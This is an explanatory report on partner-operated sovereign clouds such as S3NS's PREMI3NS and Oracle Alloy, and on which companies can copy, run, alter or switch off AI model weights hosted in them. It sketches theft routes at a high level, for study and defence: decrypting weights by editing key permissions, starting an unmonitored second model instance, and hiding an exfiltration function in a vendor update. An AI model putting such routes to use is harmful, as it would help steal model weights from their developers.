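# Partner-operated sovereign clouds and the custody of AI model weights

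## Who does what in a partner-run cloud, and what it means to reach model weights

A partner-operated sovereign cloud, or partner-run cloud, is a cloud that a local company runs on technology it licenses from a foreign cloud provider. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs one on Google's software. Oracle licenses its cloud to local companies under the name Oracle Alloy. The buyers are mostly governments and regulated businesses that want the foreign provider's tools but worry about foreign surveillance or a foreign decision to cut them off. Sellers present the arrangement as a middle ground between a cloud the foreign provider runs itself and one that a local company builds and runs alone.

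Some of these buyers now want AI models in such clouds, which means putting the models' weights there. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training accounts for nearly all the expense, and someone who steals the weights avoids it. Weight custody is the practical and legal power to decide who may copy, run, alter or delete a set of weights. In a partner-run cloud, several companies share that power, and it takes some care to work out which company holds which part.

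### From upload to serving

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer agrees to let a ministry use its model inside a partner-run cloud, on condition that nobody else gets the weights.

The developer's engineers start by ordering storage and servers with GPUs, the chips that run AI models. They do this through the control plane, the software that creates, configures, monitors and deletes everything running in a cloud. The foreign provider wrote this software, and the local company's staff run it. The engineers can see only their own account. Some of the local company's staff can see much more because they have administrator access, which lets them issue commands across many accounts or log in to the underlying machines.

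Then the engineers upload the file. Encryption in transit scrambles data while it crosses a network, so no one on the line can read it, but it protects the data only until a cloud server decrypts it. That server then has readable weights unless the developer encrypted the file before uploading it. OVHcloud's *Encrypt your server-side objects with SSE-C or SSE-OMK*, a guide from the French cloud company, lists three ways to encrypt a stored file: the provider creates and keeps the key, the customer sends its own key with every request, or the customer encrypts the file on its own computers and uploads the result.

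Sending your own key protects a file less than it seems to, because the storage server does the encrypting and so needs the key. According to *Server-Side Encryption with Customer-Managed Keys (SSE-C) on cloud environment*, a guide from EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency, the server uses the key during the request and then removes it from memory. Until then, the key and the readable file are both on a machine that somebody else runs. To hand over only ciphertext, a developer has to encrypt the file on its own machines before uploading it.

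Weights on disk are data at rest. Cloud storage often encrypts such data with one key and encrypts that key with a second. Scaleway, another French provider, does this for stored objects and holds the second key in its key manager. Providers commonly keep the second key in a hardware key store, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, states that its key material exists unencrypted only inside such devices and only during use.

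A thief may be able to decrypt model weights without taking the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that with a key service, decryption depends on having permission to use the key rather than knowing it, and an administrator can edit permissions. In the paper's example, an intruder takes over the administrator account of a model developer hosted at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies their key. The intruder then edits one policy and decrypts all the weights, while the key stays on its device. Somebody without any such permission, such as a technician who looks after the disks, can still copy the encrypted weights. The technician cannot read them at the time, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a patient thief can keep the copy until the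 key service fails or the cipher is broken.

When the model service starts up, it requests that the key service unlock the file. If the key service is part of the cloud, the cloud's operators can reach it both physically and over the network, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that these operators could bypass its policies. Under external key management, the key service is outside the cloud, and a system that somebody else controls must approve each unlocking. This is a real improvement, but after approval the serving machine still has the weights in readable form.

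The weights have to be decrypted before the model can run. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size. A serving program such as the open-source vLLM downloads the model and loads its weights, usually into GPU memory, as numbers that the chip can multiply. The weights are now data in use. The developer's virtual machine runs on top of a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several customers. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine above it. The weights are therefore most exposed at this stage, which lasts as long as the service runs. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that isolate data during use, is designed to close this gap.

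Finally, the ministry's staff send in questions and get text back. They don't receive the weights, so they cannot copy the model. However, someone who collects enough answers can try to train an imitation, which RAND also counts as a risk.

### The roles

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe hosted AI as having three parties: a model owner, a data owner who sends in the questions, and a service provider. This works well enough for a model on Amazon's or Google's own cloud. In a partner-run cloud, more than one organization shares the service provider's role, which causes most of the difficulty in analyzing it.

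The *technology owner* is the company that writes and licenses the cloud software, such as Google, Oracle or Microsoft. The *operator* is the company whose staff run the cloud day to day. The *key holder* is whoever controls the encryption keys that unlock stored data, including weights. Judging by the intruder example, this label should also cover anyone who can edit the key service's permissions, whatever their title in the contract. The *model owner* is the developer that owns the weights, or sometimes a company that has adapted another developer's model with its own data. The *customer*, such as the ministry, rents the cloud and uses the model. The *host state* is the country where the data centre stands.

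One organization often has several of these roles. When Google serves its own Gemini models from its own cloud, it is the technology owner, operator and model owner, and by default the key holder too. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own files is the customer and also the model owner of the adapted version. The operator can also change while the technology stays the same. Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud that Google, the customer or a partner may run, the company said in ITPro's *Google is getting serious on cloud sovereignty*.

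In Google Cloud Dedicated, Google's partner-run product, the local partner by default both runs the machines and controls the keys. Google Cloud states that the partner has exclusive control of identity management, authentication and the cryptographic roots of trust, and that Google's standard operators have no direct access. If Google's claims are true, this arrangement does a lot to keep its staff away from the weights. It does much less for a model owner who is worried about the local partner, since the partner has both roles.

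### Four kinds of reach

"Access to the weights" can mean at least four things, and an arrangement that is good on one may be poor on another.

Security writers worry most about copying, with reason, since a copy can't be taken back. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and leaves out a model's integrity, its availability and the misuse of its legitimate interfaces. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the structure of the weights may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so the developer may lose more than the model itself. The defender's main advantage is the size of the files, since frontier models ran to terabytes when RAND wrote, and a transfer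 that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password.

An operator's administrator could use a model without permission and without copying its weights out of the building. The administrator could start a second instance, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and ask it anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list duplicating a service among a control plane's ordinary functions. Because terabytes of weights would not cross the network boundary, the alarm that might detect a copy would not go off. The second instance's electricity use and GPU hours would leave traces, but in records that the operator keeps.

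Alteration covers changes to the weights and to the software around them, which is probably the easier target. Someone could remove a filter, record the ministry's questions, or secretly replace the model with a weaker one. Altered software could also be used to copy the weights, because the program that loads them handles them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that if the service provider builds this program, the model owner cannot be sure that it contains no extra function for leaking the weights. In a partner-run cloud, at least two companies may work on such software, since one writes the platform and another installs it.

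Switching off is the crudest of the four. The operator can do it through the control plane or by cutting the power. The key holder can do it by refusing to unlock the file at the next restart. Microsoft sells this ability as a feature. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time. However, an external key does not stop the operator from shutting down the machines.

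The parties fear different kinds of reach. A model owner fears copying most, while a ministry that has built its casework around a model, and the state behind that ministry, may care far more about someone abroad turning the model off. Cutting the cloud's connection to the technology owner helps protect the ministry from a shutdown, but it also gives the model owner fewer ways to see what happens to the weights. Much of the disagreement about these clouds seems to come from each side being rightly concerned about a different danger.

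RAND notes that once a developer has released a model to the public, securing particular copies of its weights no longer has any value. A customer that runs a published model in a partner-run cloud doesn't need to worry about someone copying the weights, but it still faces the same risks that someone will alter them or switch the model off.

### Able, allowed, unseen

In a partner-run cloud, the access that contracts permit often differs from the access that the hardware and software allow. An operator's administrator may be able to read the memory of a GPU server without having the right to do so. A court in the technology owner's home country may claim a right to the data, but the company it orders to hand the data over may have no login to the machines.

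More than one state can claim authority over the same data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, distinguish the territorial principle, which gives the host state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, from the nationality principle, which lets a state give orders to its own companies wherever they work. They collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value, so data centres often had a foreign operator. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, which accounted for 36 percent of the value.

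Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data centre or provided the cloud services in it. For a cloud that Thales runs on Google's software, it is therefore debatable which company's nationality to record, and the operator's nationality is what a partner-run cloud is meant to change. They also note that a legal claim is not the same as control, because whether a government gets what it asks for depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and the treaties in force.

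The division of roles also affects who would notice misuse of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key that unlocks the weights and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when it is needed. A model owner with an external key system has its own record of each time the weights are unlocked, which the operator's staff cannot alter. After that, only the operator's logs record what happens inside the serving machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders find it hard to verify a provider's limits on its own staff. As an example of an attempt, they cite an outside security firm's review of AWS's claims about its server design. In a partner-run cloud, a model owner would want to verify the limits on two companies' staff, but the second company can also notice what the first one does.

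### Between a foreign region and a local cloud

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University sort the "sovereign" clouds that big American companies sell into three tiers: clouds that the American company runs itself with extra controls, clouds that a local partner runs, and disconnected clouds for defence and similar uses. Local companies such as OVHcloud and Germany's STACKIT fall outside these tiers and present themselves as alternatives to the American providers. The table shows who writes and who runs the technology in some of the clouds that the Stanford brief and Google describe.

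| Cloud | Technology owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS | AWS, through German subsidiaries with staff resident in the EU |
| S3NS, France | Google | S3NS, with Thales as majority owner |
| Bleu, France | Microsoft | A joint venture of French telecom and IT companies |
| Google Cloud Air-Gapped | Google | Google, the customer or a partner |
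| OVHcloud | OVHcloud | OVHcloud |

Only S3NS and Bleu are partner-run by definition; Google's disconnected cloud may or may not be run by a partner. Market labels don't reliably show who runs a cloud. For counting purposes, Meinhardt and colleagues put the AWS cloud in the same tier as S3NS and Bleu because local staff run it, though they acknowledge that AWS owns it entirely and that the legal protection is narrower. Google has also sold a product with "partners" in its name in which the partner does not run the cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Scope of Sovereign Controls by Partners Solutions* (2024), partners add their own security measures to Google's services, including external key management. A local company can therefore be the key holder while Google remains the operator.

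A locally built cloud also depends on foreign suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues found notable foreign dependencies at all the smaller companies they looked at, on Nvidia's chips for example, and concluded that the American offerings "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Stanford's institute takes money from Google, Microsoft, AWS and Nvidia, and one of the four authors consults for Google. The conclusion is unfavorable to these funders, which is some reason to trust it. But the study is a survey of public announcements and can lag behind events. It describes S3NS as still pursuing France's highest cloud security qualification in July 2026, although the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had granted it in its *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), dated 17 December 2025.

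People disagree about how much a local operator protects model weights. Some consider it a real barrier, because the foreign company's staff have no access and those who do answer to local courts. Others reply that the technology owner keeps control whoever runs the cloud, since it writes the software, issues the updates and can end the licence. A model owner may count each additional operator as another set of people who could take the weights. Still others think encryption should protect the weights and the choice of operator is the wrong thing to argue about. Anthropic, which has its own weights to guard, is researching systems in which data is readable only inside servers that can be proven trustworthy.

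## The view that a local operator is a real barrier: S3NS and Google's technology

Google has two ways to reach data stored in a cloud that runs on its software. A Google employee can log in, or the software can access the data without anyone logging in. S3NS claims to have blocked both. It says that only its own staff have logins, and that they must approve every piece of software Google sends before it runs. If both claims are true, Google can't copy, run, change or switch off a model that a developer has placed there unless S3NS lets it in.

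S3NS provides the best argument for a local operator, and that argument is better supported than most sales claims. ANSSI examined S3NS before granting it SecNumCloud, the agency's qualification for clouds, which includes protection against non-European law. In April 2026, ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry that S3NS was then the only "hybrid", or partner-run, cloud with the qualification (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026, the hearing record).

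### Inside PREMI3NS

PREMI3NS, the product that ANSSI qualified, is a copy of Google Cloud on separate machines. The machines are in three data centres in the Paris area, which form one region, meaning a group of sites that can cover for each other. LeMagIT's *Cloud public : S3NS dévoile son offre SecNumCloud à Paris*, a French trade press report from February 2026, counted 27 services: 18 for infrastructure such as virtual machines, storage and networking, three for databases and data analysis, and six for administration. S3NS had 68 client companies, about half of them still trying it out, and charged roughly 20 percent more than Google does for the same services.

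Customers can already run AI models on PREMI3NS. The industry analyst Patience (2026) reports in *S3NS & Sovereignty* that the catalogue includes Nvidia H100 GPUs and that customers can deploy models on them in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The GPUs come in groups of eight. Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company that had moved four of its roughly 15 internal services to PREMI3NS, told the same meeting that this made small jobs expensive.

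PREMI3NS uses Google Cloud Dedicated. According to Google Cloud, local staff do everything in this service from guarding the building and repairing the hardware to answering customers' support requests. The partner also issues the bills, and a customer's consumption does not appear in Google's own console. Thales' press release *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* states that only S3NS employees operate and manage PREMI3NS. S3NS has nearly 200 employees.

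PREMI3NS keeps one link to Google, which supplies its software. Google calls this link the Boundary Proxy, a checkpoint between Google's network and the partner's cloud. The partner must review and approve whatever passes through in either direction. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*, written while S3NS was still waiting for its qualification, probably goes too far in describing a "complete disconnection from the internet or public cloud", since updates arrive every day and the catalogue includes ordinary networking services.

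For model weights, guarding outgoing traffic may matter more than guarding incoming traffic, because the files are so large. The Boundary Proxy covers only traffic with Google, so a careful thief would use another connection. However, S3NS's chief executive, Cyprien Falque, told the February meeting that equipment in the data centres guards against leaks and monitors all communication with the outside. Two security operations centres (teams that watch for intrusions around the clock) monitor activity inside. In Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, Victor Vuillard, S3NS's technical and security director, says that S3NS runs one and Thales the other, and that ANSSI has certified the Thales centre. He calls the combination "extremely robust". The Thales team adds protection against Google or a criminal, but it adds less against S3NS's own staff, because Thales is S3NS's parent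 company.

Thales has also put its own internal IT and sensitive engineering work on PREMI3NS. A defence group has a lot to lose if an American company can read its designs, so this is fairly good evidence that Thales believes the barrier keeps Google out. It doesn't show whether other customers can trust the operator, because Thales doesn't have to rely on an outside company to run the cloud.

SAP, OpenText and ServiceNow have agreed to offer their business software on S3NS, and Ducellier (2026) reports in *Cloud de confiance : ServiceNow rejoint SAP et OpenText sur S3NS* that Thales will manage the ServiceNow version. These companies are the nearest thing to model owners among S3NS's partners, because they let another firm run a product they would not want copied. But ServiceNow already lets customers install its software on their own premises, so a copy in a French data centre poses much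 less risk to it than to a developer that has never let its weights out of its control.

### How an update gets in

Google's software is harder to guard against than Google's employees. It runs everywhere in PREMI3NS, including on the machines that would hold a model's weights, and Google changes it constantly. S3NS handles these changes with a quarantine procedure, which Vuillard describes in the Thales article.

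1. Google releases an update, and S3NS intercepts it before it can reach the live cloud.
2. S3NS sends it to a separate quarantine environment, which contains no customer data.
3. Automated tools open each binary and check it against a series of security criteria. A binary is a program in the form that a machine runs, after software has translated it from the source code that programmers write. Working out what a binary does without relying on that source is called reverse engineering.
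4. S3NS runs the new version and compares its behaviour with that of the previous one.
5. S3NS decides whether to allow the update into the production environment, where the customers are.

As a hypothetical example, an update to a storage program might carry an extra function that looks for very large files and sends them to an outside address. Google might have added it under orders, or an intruder at Google might have added it without the company's knowledge. The function can't steal any weights while the update is in quarantine, because there are none there. S3NS's tools may find the address in the binary, or networking code that a storage program shouldn't need. When the new version runs, it may try to make connections that the old one never made. This comparison could miss the function if it stays inactive until a real model is present, and Strubel conceded at the hearing that examining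 code does not reveal every vulnerability.

The procedure has to handle an average of five million updated system components a year, according to Thales, or about 13,700 a day. Thales doesn't define a component, and the figure may count the same program many times. Still, a staff of 200 can't read that many changes, so tools must do almost all of the checking and people must look only at what the tools flag. This fits what Falque told the February meeting, that S3NS has access to Google Cloud's source code "in real time" and audits it when it has doubts about a critical part. Strubel described a more thorough process. He said French teams can inspect and test every update, and that they analyse the code systematically. Both accounts may be right if the systematic analysis is automated and people rarely read the code closely.

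A second mismatch seems more important. Google Cloud states that local operators "build all components directly from source", meaning that the partner compiles the source code into binaries itself, while Vuillard talks about opening binaries that Google has released. The difference matters to anyone who relies on S3NS's access to the source, because S3NS knows that a program it builds itself matches the code it could read. If Google sends a finished binary, S3NS also has to establish that the binary came from that code and nothing else. Google makes its statement under the heading of security-critical systems, so perhaps S3NS builds the identity and key systems from source and receives the rest ready-made. That would be sensible, but much of the software that handles weights would then arrive as finished binaries.

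Despite these doubts, S3NS checks its supplier far more closely than most organizations do. Strubel noted, with some irony, that S3NS scrutinizes Google's updates much more than French ministries and companies scrutinize Microsoft's, which install almost automatically. A ministry that hosts a model on its own Windows servers because it doesn't trust a partner-run cloud might have less control over its American supplier's changes.

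### CRYPT3NS only holds the keys

S3NS also sells CRYPT3NS, a similarly named product with a much weaker barrier. The customer's data stays in Google's ordinary regions in France, Belgium or the Netherlands, on machines that Google's staff run, and S3NS manages only the encryption keys. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in a directory of cloud providers, describes a key system that S3NS and Thales operate outside Google's infrastructure, with a central log of every decryption request. Google Cloud's *Scope of Data Boundary by Partners Solutions* lists three controls for this type of partner arrangement: external key management, a record of access by Google's personnel, and a stated justification for each use of a key.

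If the ministry from the earlier example put its model on CRYPT3NS, S3NS would see each request to unlock the weights and could refuse it. But once S3NS agreed, the readable weights would be on a machine that Google runs, and S3NS would have no say over who logs in to it. Google does restrict its own staff. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* says that nobody can reach the company's foundational services alone and that even emergency access needs another Google employee's approval. In PREMI3NS, the person who approves access works for a different company, in another country. Most of the argument for a local operator depends on this difference, and CRYPT3NS doesn't have it.

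A customer who says "We host it with S3NS" could mean either product. Only PREMI3NS has the SecNumCloud qualification, so a model owner should ask which one the customer means.

### What ANSSI has attested

In a three-page decision dated 17 December 2025, ANSSI states that S3NS's service complies with version 3.2 of the SecNumCloud rules for rented infrastructure, managed platforms such as databases, and containers. ANSSI also attests that the service offers protection against non-European law. The decision is valid for three years, provided that S3NS keeps the commitments it made under the qualification process. The only condition of use is a recommendation that customers follow the advice in an annex to the rules. The decision mentions neither Google nor the quarantine procedure.

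The details are in the rules and in the evaluation reports, which ANSSI cites without reproducing. Patience counts 276 requirements in 15 chapters, covering subjects such as cryptology, access control, network security and business continuity, and Forrester gives the same total. But slides from OSSIR, a French information security association, list more than 700 individual requirements, and Strubel told the inquiry that there were 1,200 checkpoints. These figures probably don't contradict each other. According to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, evaluators use a grid that lists the minimum checks for each requirement, so there are more checks than requirements.

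Several of the requirements directly affect who could access a model. According to Thales, ANSSI examines the profile and location of administrators, the use of dedicated and isolated workstations, and the role of subcontractors. The qualification also requires yearly audits and a full review every three years. LeMagIT reports that ANSSI re-examines a third of the offering each year.

Strubel told the inquiry that the word "hybrid" is misleading, because every cloud with the qualification depends to some degree on non-European operating systems, databases or virtualization software. He judges a cloud by who operates it, and argues that technology suppliers cannot cut off the service if the European company runs the infrastructure and they have neither access to the data nor a part in daily operations. ANSSI reached the opposite conclusion about 5G networks. Suppliers have to work on those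 networks directly, so the only way to deal with an untrusted one is to exclude it. The argument for S3NS therefore depends on a fact that could change, which is whether Google can always stay out of the running system, even when something breaks that only Google's engineers understand.

Strubel also made clear that SecNumCloud does not protect data from the cloud's operator. It relies on the operator to protect the data from everyone else, so it requires the operator to be European. The French government made a broader claim in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, saying that a qualified cloud ensures the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A reader could easily take this to include protection from the cloud company's own administrators. The difference may not matter to a French ministry that trusts Thales, but ANSSI's decision gives a foreign developer with unreleased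 weights no assurance about S3NS itself.

The statements in favour of S3NS therefore vary a good deal in authority.

| Statement | Who makes it | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| The service follows the SecNumCloud rules and offers protection against non-European law | ANSSI, in a formal decision | ANSSI |
| In a qualified cloud, technology suppliers have no access to data | ANSSI's head, under oath | Assemblée nationale |
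| French teams have the source code and can inspect every update | ANSSI's head, under oath, and S3NS | Assemblée nationale, Thales |
| Tools open each binary in quarantine and compare its behaviour with the old version's | S3NS | Thales |
| The source code is available in real time | S3NS | LeMagIT |
| The partner approves whatever passes between Google and the cloud | Google | Google Cloud |

The lower rows may well be accurate. ANSSI's evaluators presumably saw the update procedure in use, and a company that misdescribed it would risk its qualification. But the details that matter most for weights, such as how S3NS treats a suspicious binary, come from people who sell the service. The Thales article doesn't give the number of updates S3NS has refused, which would be more useful than the five million figure.

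The catalogue that ANSSI first qualified did not include the programs that would handle weights most directly. Patience reports that S3NS planned to add the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, in the second half of 2026, including a registry that stores models and a service that runs them. At first, these would be for openly released models only. The additions will go through a quicker review than the original services did. Falque said that S3NS can now do its own risk analysis of a new service and present it to ANSSI, which should take about a month instead of six, because the new services don't change the security model. That is less obvious for software that loads a developer's unencrypted weights than for another database, so a model owner would have good reason to ask for the risk analysis.

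### A second region in Germany

On 20 May 2026, Thales and Google announced that they would repeat the arrangement in Germany. According to Google Cloud (2026), Thales will fully own and control a new German company with German staff, which will use the same technology and operating model as PREMI3NS. The service opened as a preview the same day, and the partners aim for general availability by the end of 2026. Google's product page has since also listed it as a preview, so it is too early to treat the German region as a finished example.

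Futurum Group's *Google Expands Sovereign Cloud to Address EU Data Sovereignty Requirements* named T-Systems, a German IT company, as Google's original partner for the German version. In March 2026, Patience reported only that a region was in development and that the operating arrangements were still under discussion. With Thales as the partner instead, "local operator" means something slightly different in Germany than in France. LeMagIT's *S3NS ouvre une « région » en Allemagne, aussi pour la continuité d’activité* (2026) reports that the staff and managers will all be German, many of them from Thales's existing German business, and that the service will have its own brand. But the owner is a French group, so a German ministry gets a barrier against Google that a French company controls.

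The German authorities will also judge the German region differently. Thales hopes to meet two German sets of criteria, C5 and the new C3A, as well as SecNumCloud, in both regions. At the French hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur described the German approach as a scale with several levels of control. Strubel replied that such scores are useful for measuring dependence but can't replace a qualification. In his view, a cloud is either exposed to foreign law or it isn't, and a service can get a good overall score while remaining fully exposed. If the German region meets only C3A, its customers will have a weaker official assurance than those in France, even with the same machines and procedures.

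Thales and Google advertise the two regions as backups for each other, so that a customer can keep operating in one country after a disaster in the other. A ministry that depends on a model would welcome this, but for the model's owner, a ready backup implies a second copy of the weights in another country, under another group of administrators. The contract should specify whether the customer may turn this feature on.

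### Google's code and Google's calendar

French politicians had doubts about S3NS from the start. In 2022 the centrist deputy Latombe, in *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, warned the government that S3NS's slogan, "the trusted cloud for France", could mislead buyers, because the state had announced an official label with nearly the same name. The journalist Miget (2022) reported that Latombe had also written to ANSSI and to the French data protection authority to ask whether the term could really apply to such a service. (Four years later he chaired the inquiry that heard Strubel.)

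S3NS told Miget that Google's role would be limited, essentially, to making sure that the offer met the SecNumCloud rules, developing the catalogue of services and delivering updates. But the catalogue and the updates are nearly all of the software. The obvious objection is that Google keeps the more powerful position because it writes the code and decides how it develops, while the local partner handles routine operations.

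The way S3NS plans its services gives the objection some support. According to Patience, S3NS keeps an 18-month roadmap and revises it every six months in coordination with Google's product planning. Google first delivers a new service to S3NS's infrastructure. S3NS then trains its staff, assesses the security and takes the service through qualification. In February 2026, Falque planned to add 23 services that year and another 18 in 2027, all of which Google has to supply. The waiting list in March included virtual machines with confidential computing and a tool that shows customers when administrators access their data. A model owner would want both as a check on S3NS, but would have to wait for Google to deliver them and for S3NS to finish its review.

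S3NS replies that writing the cloud's code does not give Google access to it. Vuillard says Google has helped break "all possible dependencies" between its services and the rest of its environment, so that S3NS can run them alone. In February, when journalists and customers raised concerns about backdoors and a possible cut-off, Falque pointed to the source code, the audits, the monitoring equipment and his team's ability to reverse-engineer what Google sends. Hélène Bringer, who chairs S3NS, added that Google has no vote in running the company.

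This is a fairly convincing answer to the fear of a backdoor, if the checks work as S3NS describes them. Google would have to hide something from a company that has its source code and expects trouble, and then get a very large file past monitoring equipment that it doesn't control. It would also risk a business that it is trying to expand to other countries. S3NS has less of an answer to the concern about how long it could run safely without Google's updates. It can refuse an update and keep the old version running, but that version becomes less safe as people discover flaws in it. Strubel told the inquiry that a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for every type of cloud, because security deteriorates quickly without them. S3NS could in theory use the source code to write its own fixes, but Google and its American rivals invest billions of dollars a year in their infrastructure,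 and Vuillard himself says that it is now very difficult to compete with them.

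## The view that the technology owner keeps control: Oracle Alloy

S3NS relies on Google's software but claims to keep Google's engineers out of its cloud. A company that licenses Oracle Alloy, by contrast, has to keep a network connection open so that Oracle can manage the cloud remotely. Alloy is therefore the best example for people who think that a licensed cloud changes the brand and the billing more than it changes who has control. They would advise a model owner to ask who can get into the machine that holds the weights, rather than whose name is on the login page. Oracle's engineers can probably get into that machine on Alloy, at least when something breaks.

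### From "full control" to an Oracle-managed foundation

When Oracle (2022) launched Alloy, it promised that partners could run the cloud in their own data centres "with full control of operations". A partner would decide where the data centre was, who worked in it and who had access. It could also insist on particular versions of the software and choose when to update them. An operator with all these powers would be in much the same position as S3NS.

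Oracle's 2026 documentation describes a smaller role for the operator, very close to the one critics describe. The product overview describes an "Oracle-managed cloud foundation" with a business layer on top that the operator manages. Oracle supplies the platform, operates it securely and updates it. The operator provides the building, sets prices, discounts and quotas, puts its own brand on the service and deals with customers.

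But Oracle still makes the older claim in a sales brochure, where it offers partners "full operational control". On its product page, Oracle takes a middle position. It says the operator's staff can answer customers' support requests and do all the standard work, including basic patching and service updates, and can rely on Oracle for troubleshooting, nonstandard upgrades, outages and escalations. In a blog post announcing Alloy, Oracle also said partners would control upgrades and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version), while its own engineers would handle complex problems deep in the services.

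These statements could all be true if "operations" means the routine work and each partner decides how much of it to take on. But "operate" can mean different things. Nomura Research Institute (NRI), a Japanese IT company, was the first customer of Dedicated Region, a full Oracle cloud in one customer's data centre. In the 2022 press release, an NRI executive said that NRI operated the platform "with a high level of control". Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview* describes the same product as operated by Oracle, which handles installation, patching, monitoring and maintenance. The executive may have meant the two financial applications NRI runs there, or the arrangement may have changed. Either way, a model owner who hears that a local company operates a cloud still doesn't know whether that company's staff have the administrator logins, or whether anyone else has them too.

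For model weights, unusual jobs matter more than routine ones because they can bring an engineer closer to the weights. An automated tool can install an ordinary patch without anyone opening a customer's machine. But if the GPU server that runs the ministry's model keeps crashing after restarts, an engineer may have to log in to the physical machine, inspect the hypervisor and perhaps save a copy of the memory to find the fault. On Alloy, this engineer is likely to work for Oracle, even if the operator does 95 percent of the work overall.

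### Who does which job

The table compares Alloy with Dedicated Region, which Oracle openly runs itself. Oracle has published much more about the second.

| Task | Oracle Alloy | Dedicated Region |
|---|---|---|
| Site, power and cooling | Operator | Customer |
| Physical access | Operator guards the site; the contract sets who may enter Oracle's space | Customer guards the site; Oracle does the hardware work in its secure area |
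| Customers, prices and billing | Operator | Customer, for its own departments |
| Routine patching | Operator, if it takes this on | Oracle |
| Nonstandard upgrades | Oracle | Oracle |
| Outages in the cloud platform | Oracle, when the operator escalates them | Oracle |
| Monitoring | Operator tracks capacity and uptime; Oracle monitors the region remotely | Oracle, around the clock |
| Security tickets | Apparently unpublished | Customer files them; Oracle handles them |
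| Encryption keys | Operator or end customer may hold them; detailed rules apparently unpublished | Customer plans key controls around Oracle's key service |

An Alloy operator owns or manages the building but can't freely enter all of it. Oracle's *Access Control* requires "Oracle-occupied space" to be behind at least three layers of security and doors that check two forms of identification, preferably a badge and a biometric scan. Oracle's *Security* also requires guards who have no other duties and camera footage that is kept for 90 days. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness*, which covers both products, Oracle "delivers and operates the cloud platform" inside the building that the customer has prepared. This split protects the weights against ordinary theft, since a thief would have to get past one company's guards and into the other company's space to take the disks.

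The operator's most certain control is over the electricity. Oracle's *Site Readiness Overview* requires staff on call at all hours and four weeks' notice before planned work that reduces redundancy, such as taking one of two power supplies out of service. An operator that ignored these rules could shut down every model in the building by cutting the power, and no Oracle software could prevent it.

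The business layer also gives Alloy operators control over more than branding and billing. They manage their customers' accounts from beginning to end and set the quotas, so an operator could probably stop the ministry's model without touching the server, by suspending the ministry's account or cutting its quota to zero.

The operator and Oracle monitor different things. The operator sees how much of the cloud is in use, including the number of busy and free processor cores. Oracle restricts these figures to the owner or operator of a realm, which is its term for a group of regions with a single owner or operator. The figures could help to catch an Oracle engineer who started a second copy of a model, because the extra servers would no longer be free. Oracle monitors the condition of the platform itself and needs a connection to the platform to do so.

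### The management path

In its architecture document for Alloy and Dedicated Region, Oracle requires an Internet link so that it can operate, monitor and manage the region remotely. The link consists of two 10-gigabit-per-second circuits, and Oracle's network operations centre has management authority over them.

The link gives Oracle's engineers a route to the region, but they still need logins to the machines there. The best public description of those logins is in Oracle's paper on the security architecture of its cloud. Oracle (2024) states that it builds Alloy on the same security principles as everything else. One protected part of the network contains the key management service, the identity system and the software that manages physical servers. Oracle's staff need explicit permission to enter it, and Oracle regularly reviews who has permission. Commands from this part of the network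 can restart a server through a separate management chip.

An engineer who could reach only the disks would get encrypted files, since Oracle's storage encrypts data by default. An engineer who could also change permissions in the key service might be able to decrypt a stored model, unless the developer had encrypted it before uploading it and kept the key elsewhere. An engineer who controlled the hypervisor on an ordinary server could read a running model's weights. One who could only restart the server could interrupt the model but not read anything. Engineers with access only to monitoring data could see that the machine was busy or failing, but could not see the weights.

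Oracle's paper describes these permissions as belonging to Oracle's personnel. On Alloy, the partner's engineers might have some of them instead. But if Oracle resolves the outages and manages the region remotely, its engineers presumably need some powerful logins.

The operator can't use its own firewall to keep Oracle's engineers out. Oracle lets the operator put one between the region and the Internet and block other traffic there, but Oracle's management traffic "must always pass without restriction". This rule doesn't give the engineers any new permissions on storage or GPU servers. S3NS, by contrast, can refuse Google's traffic.

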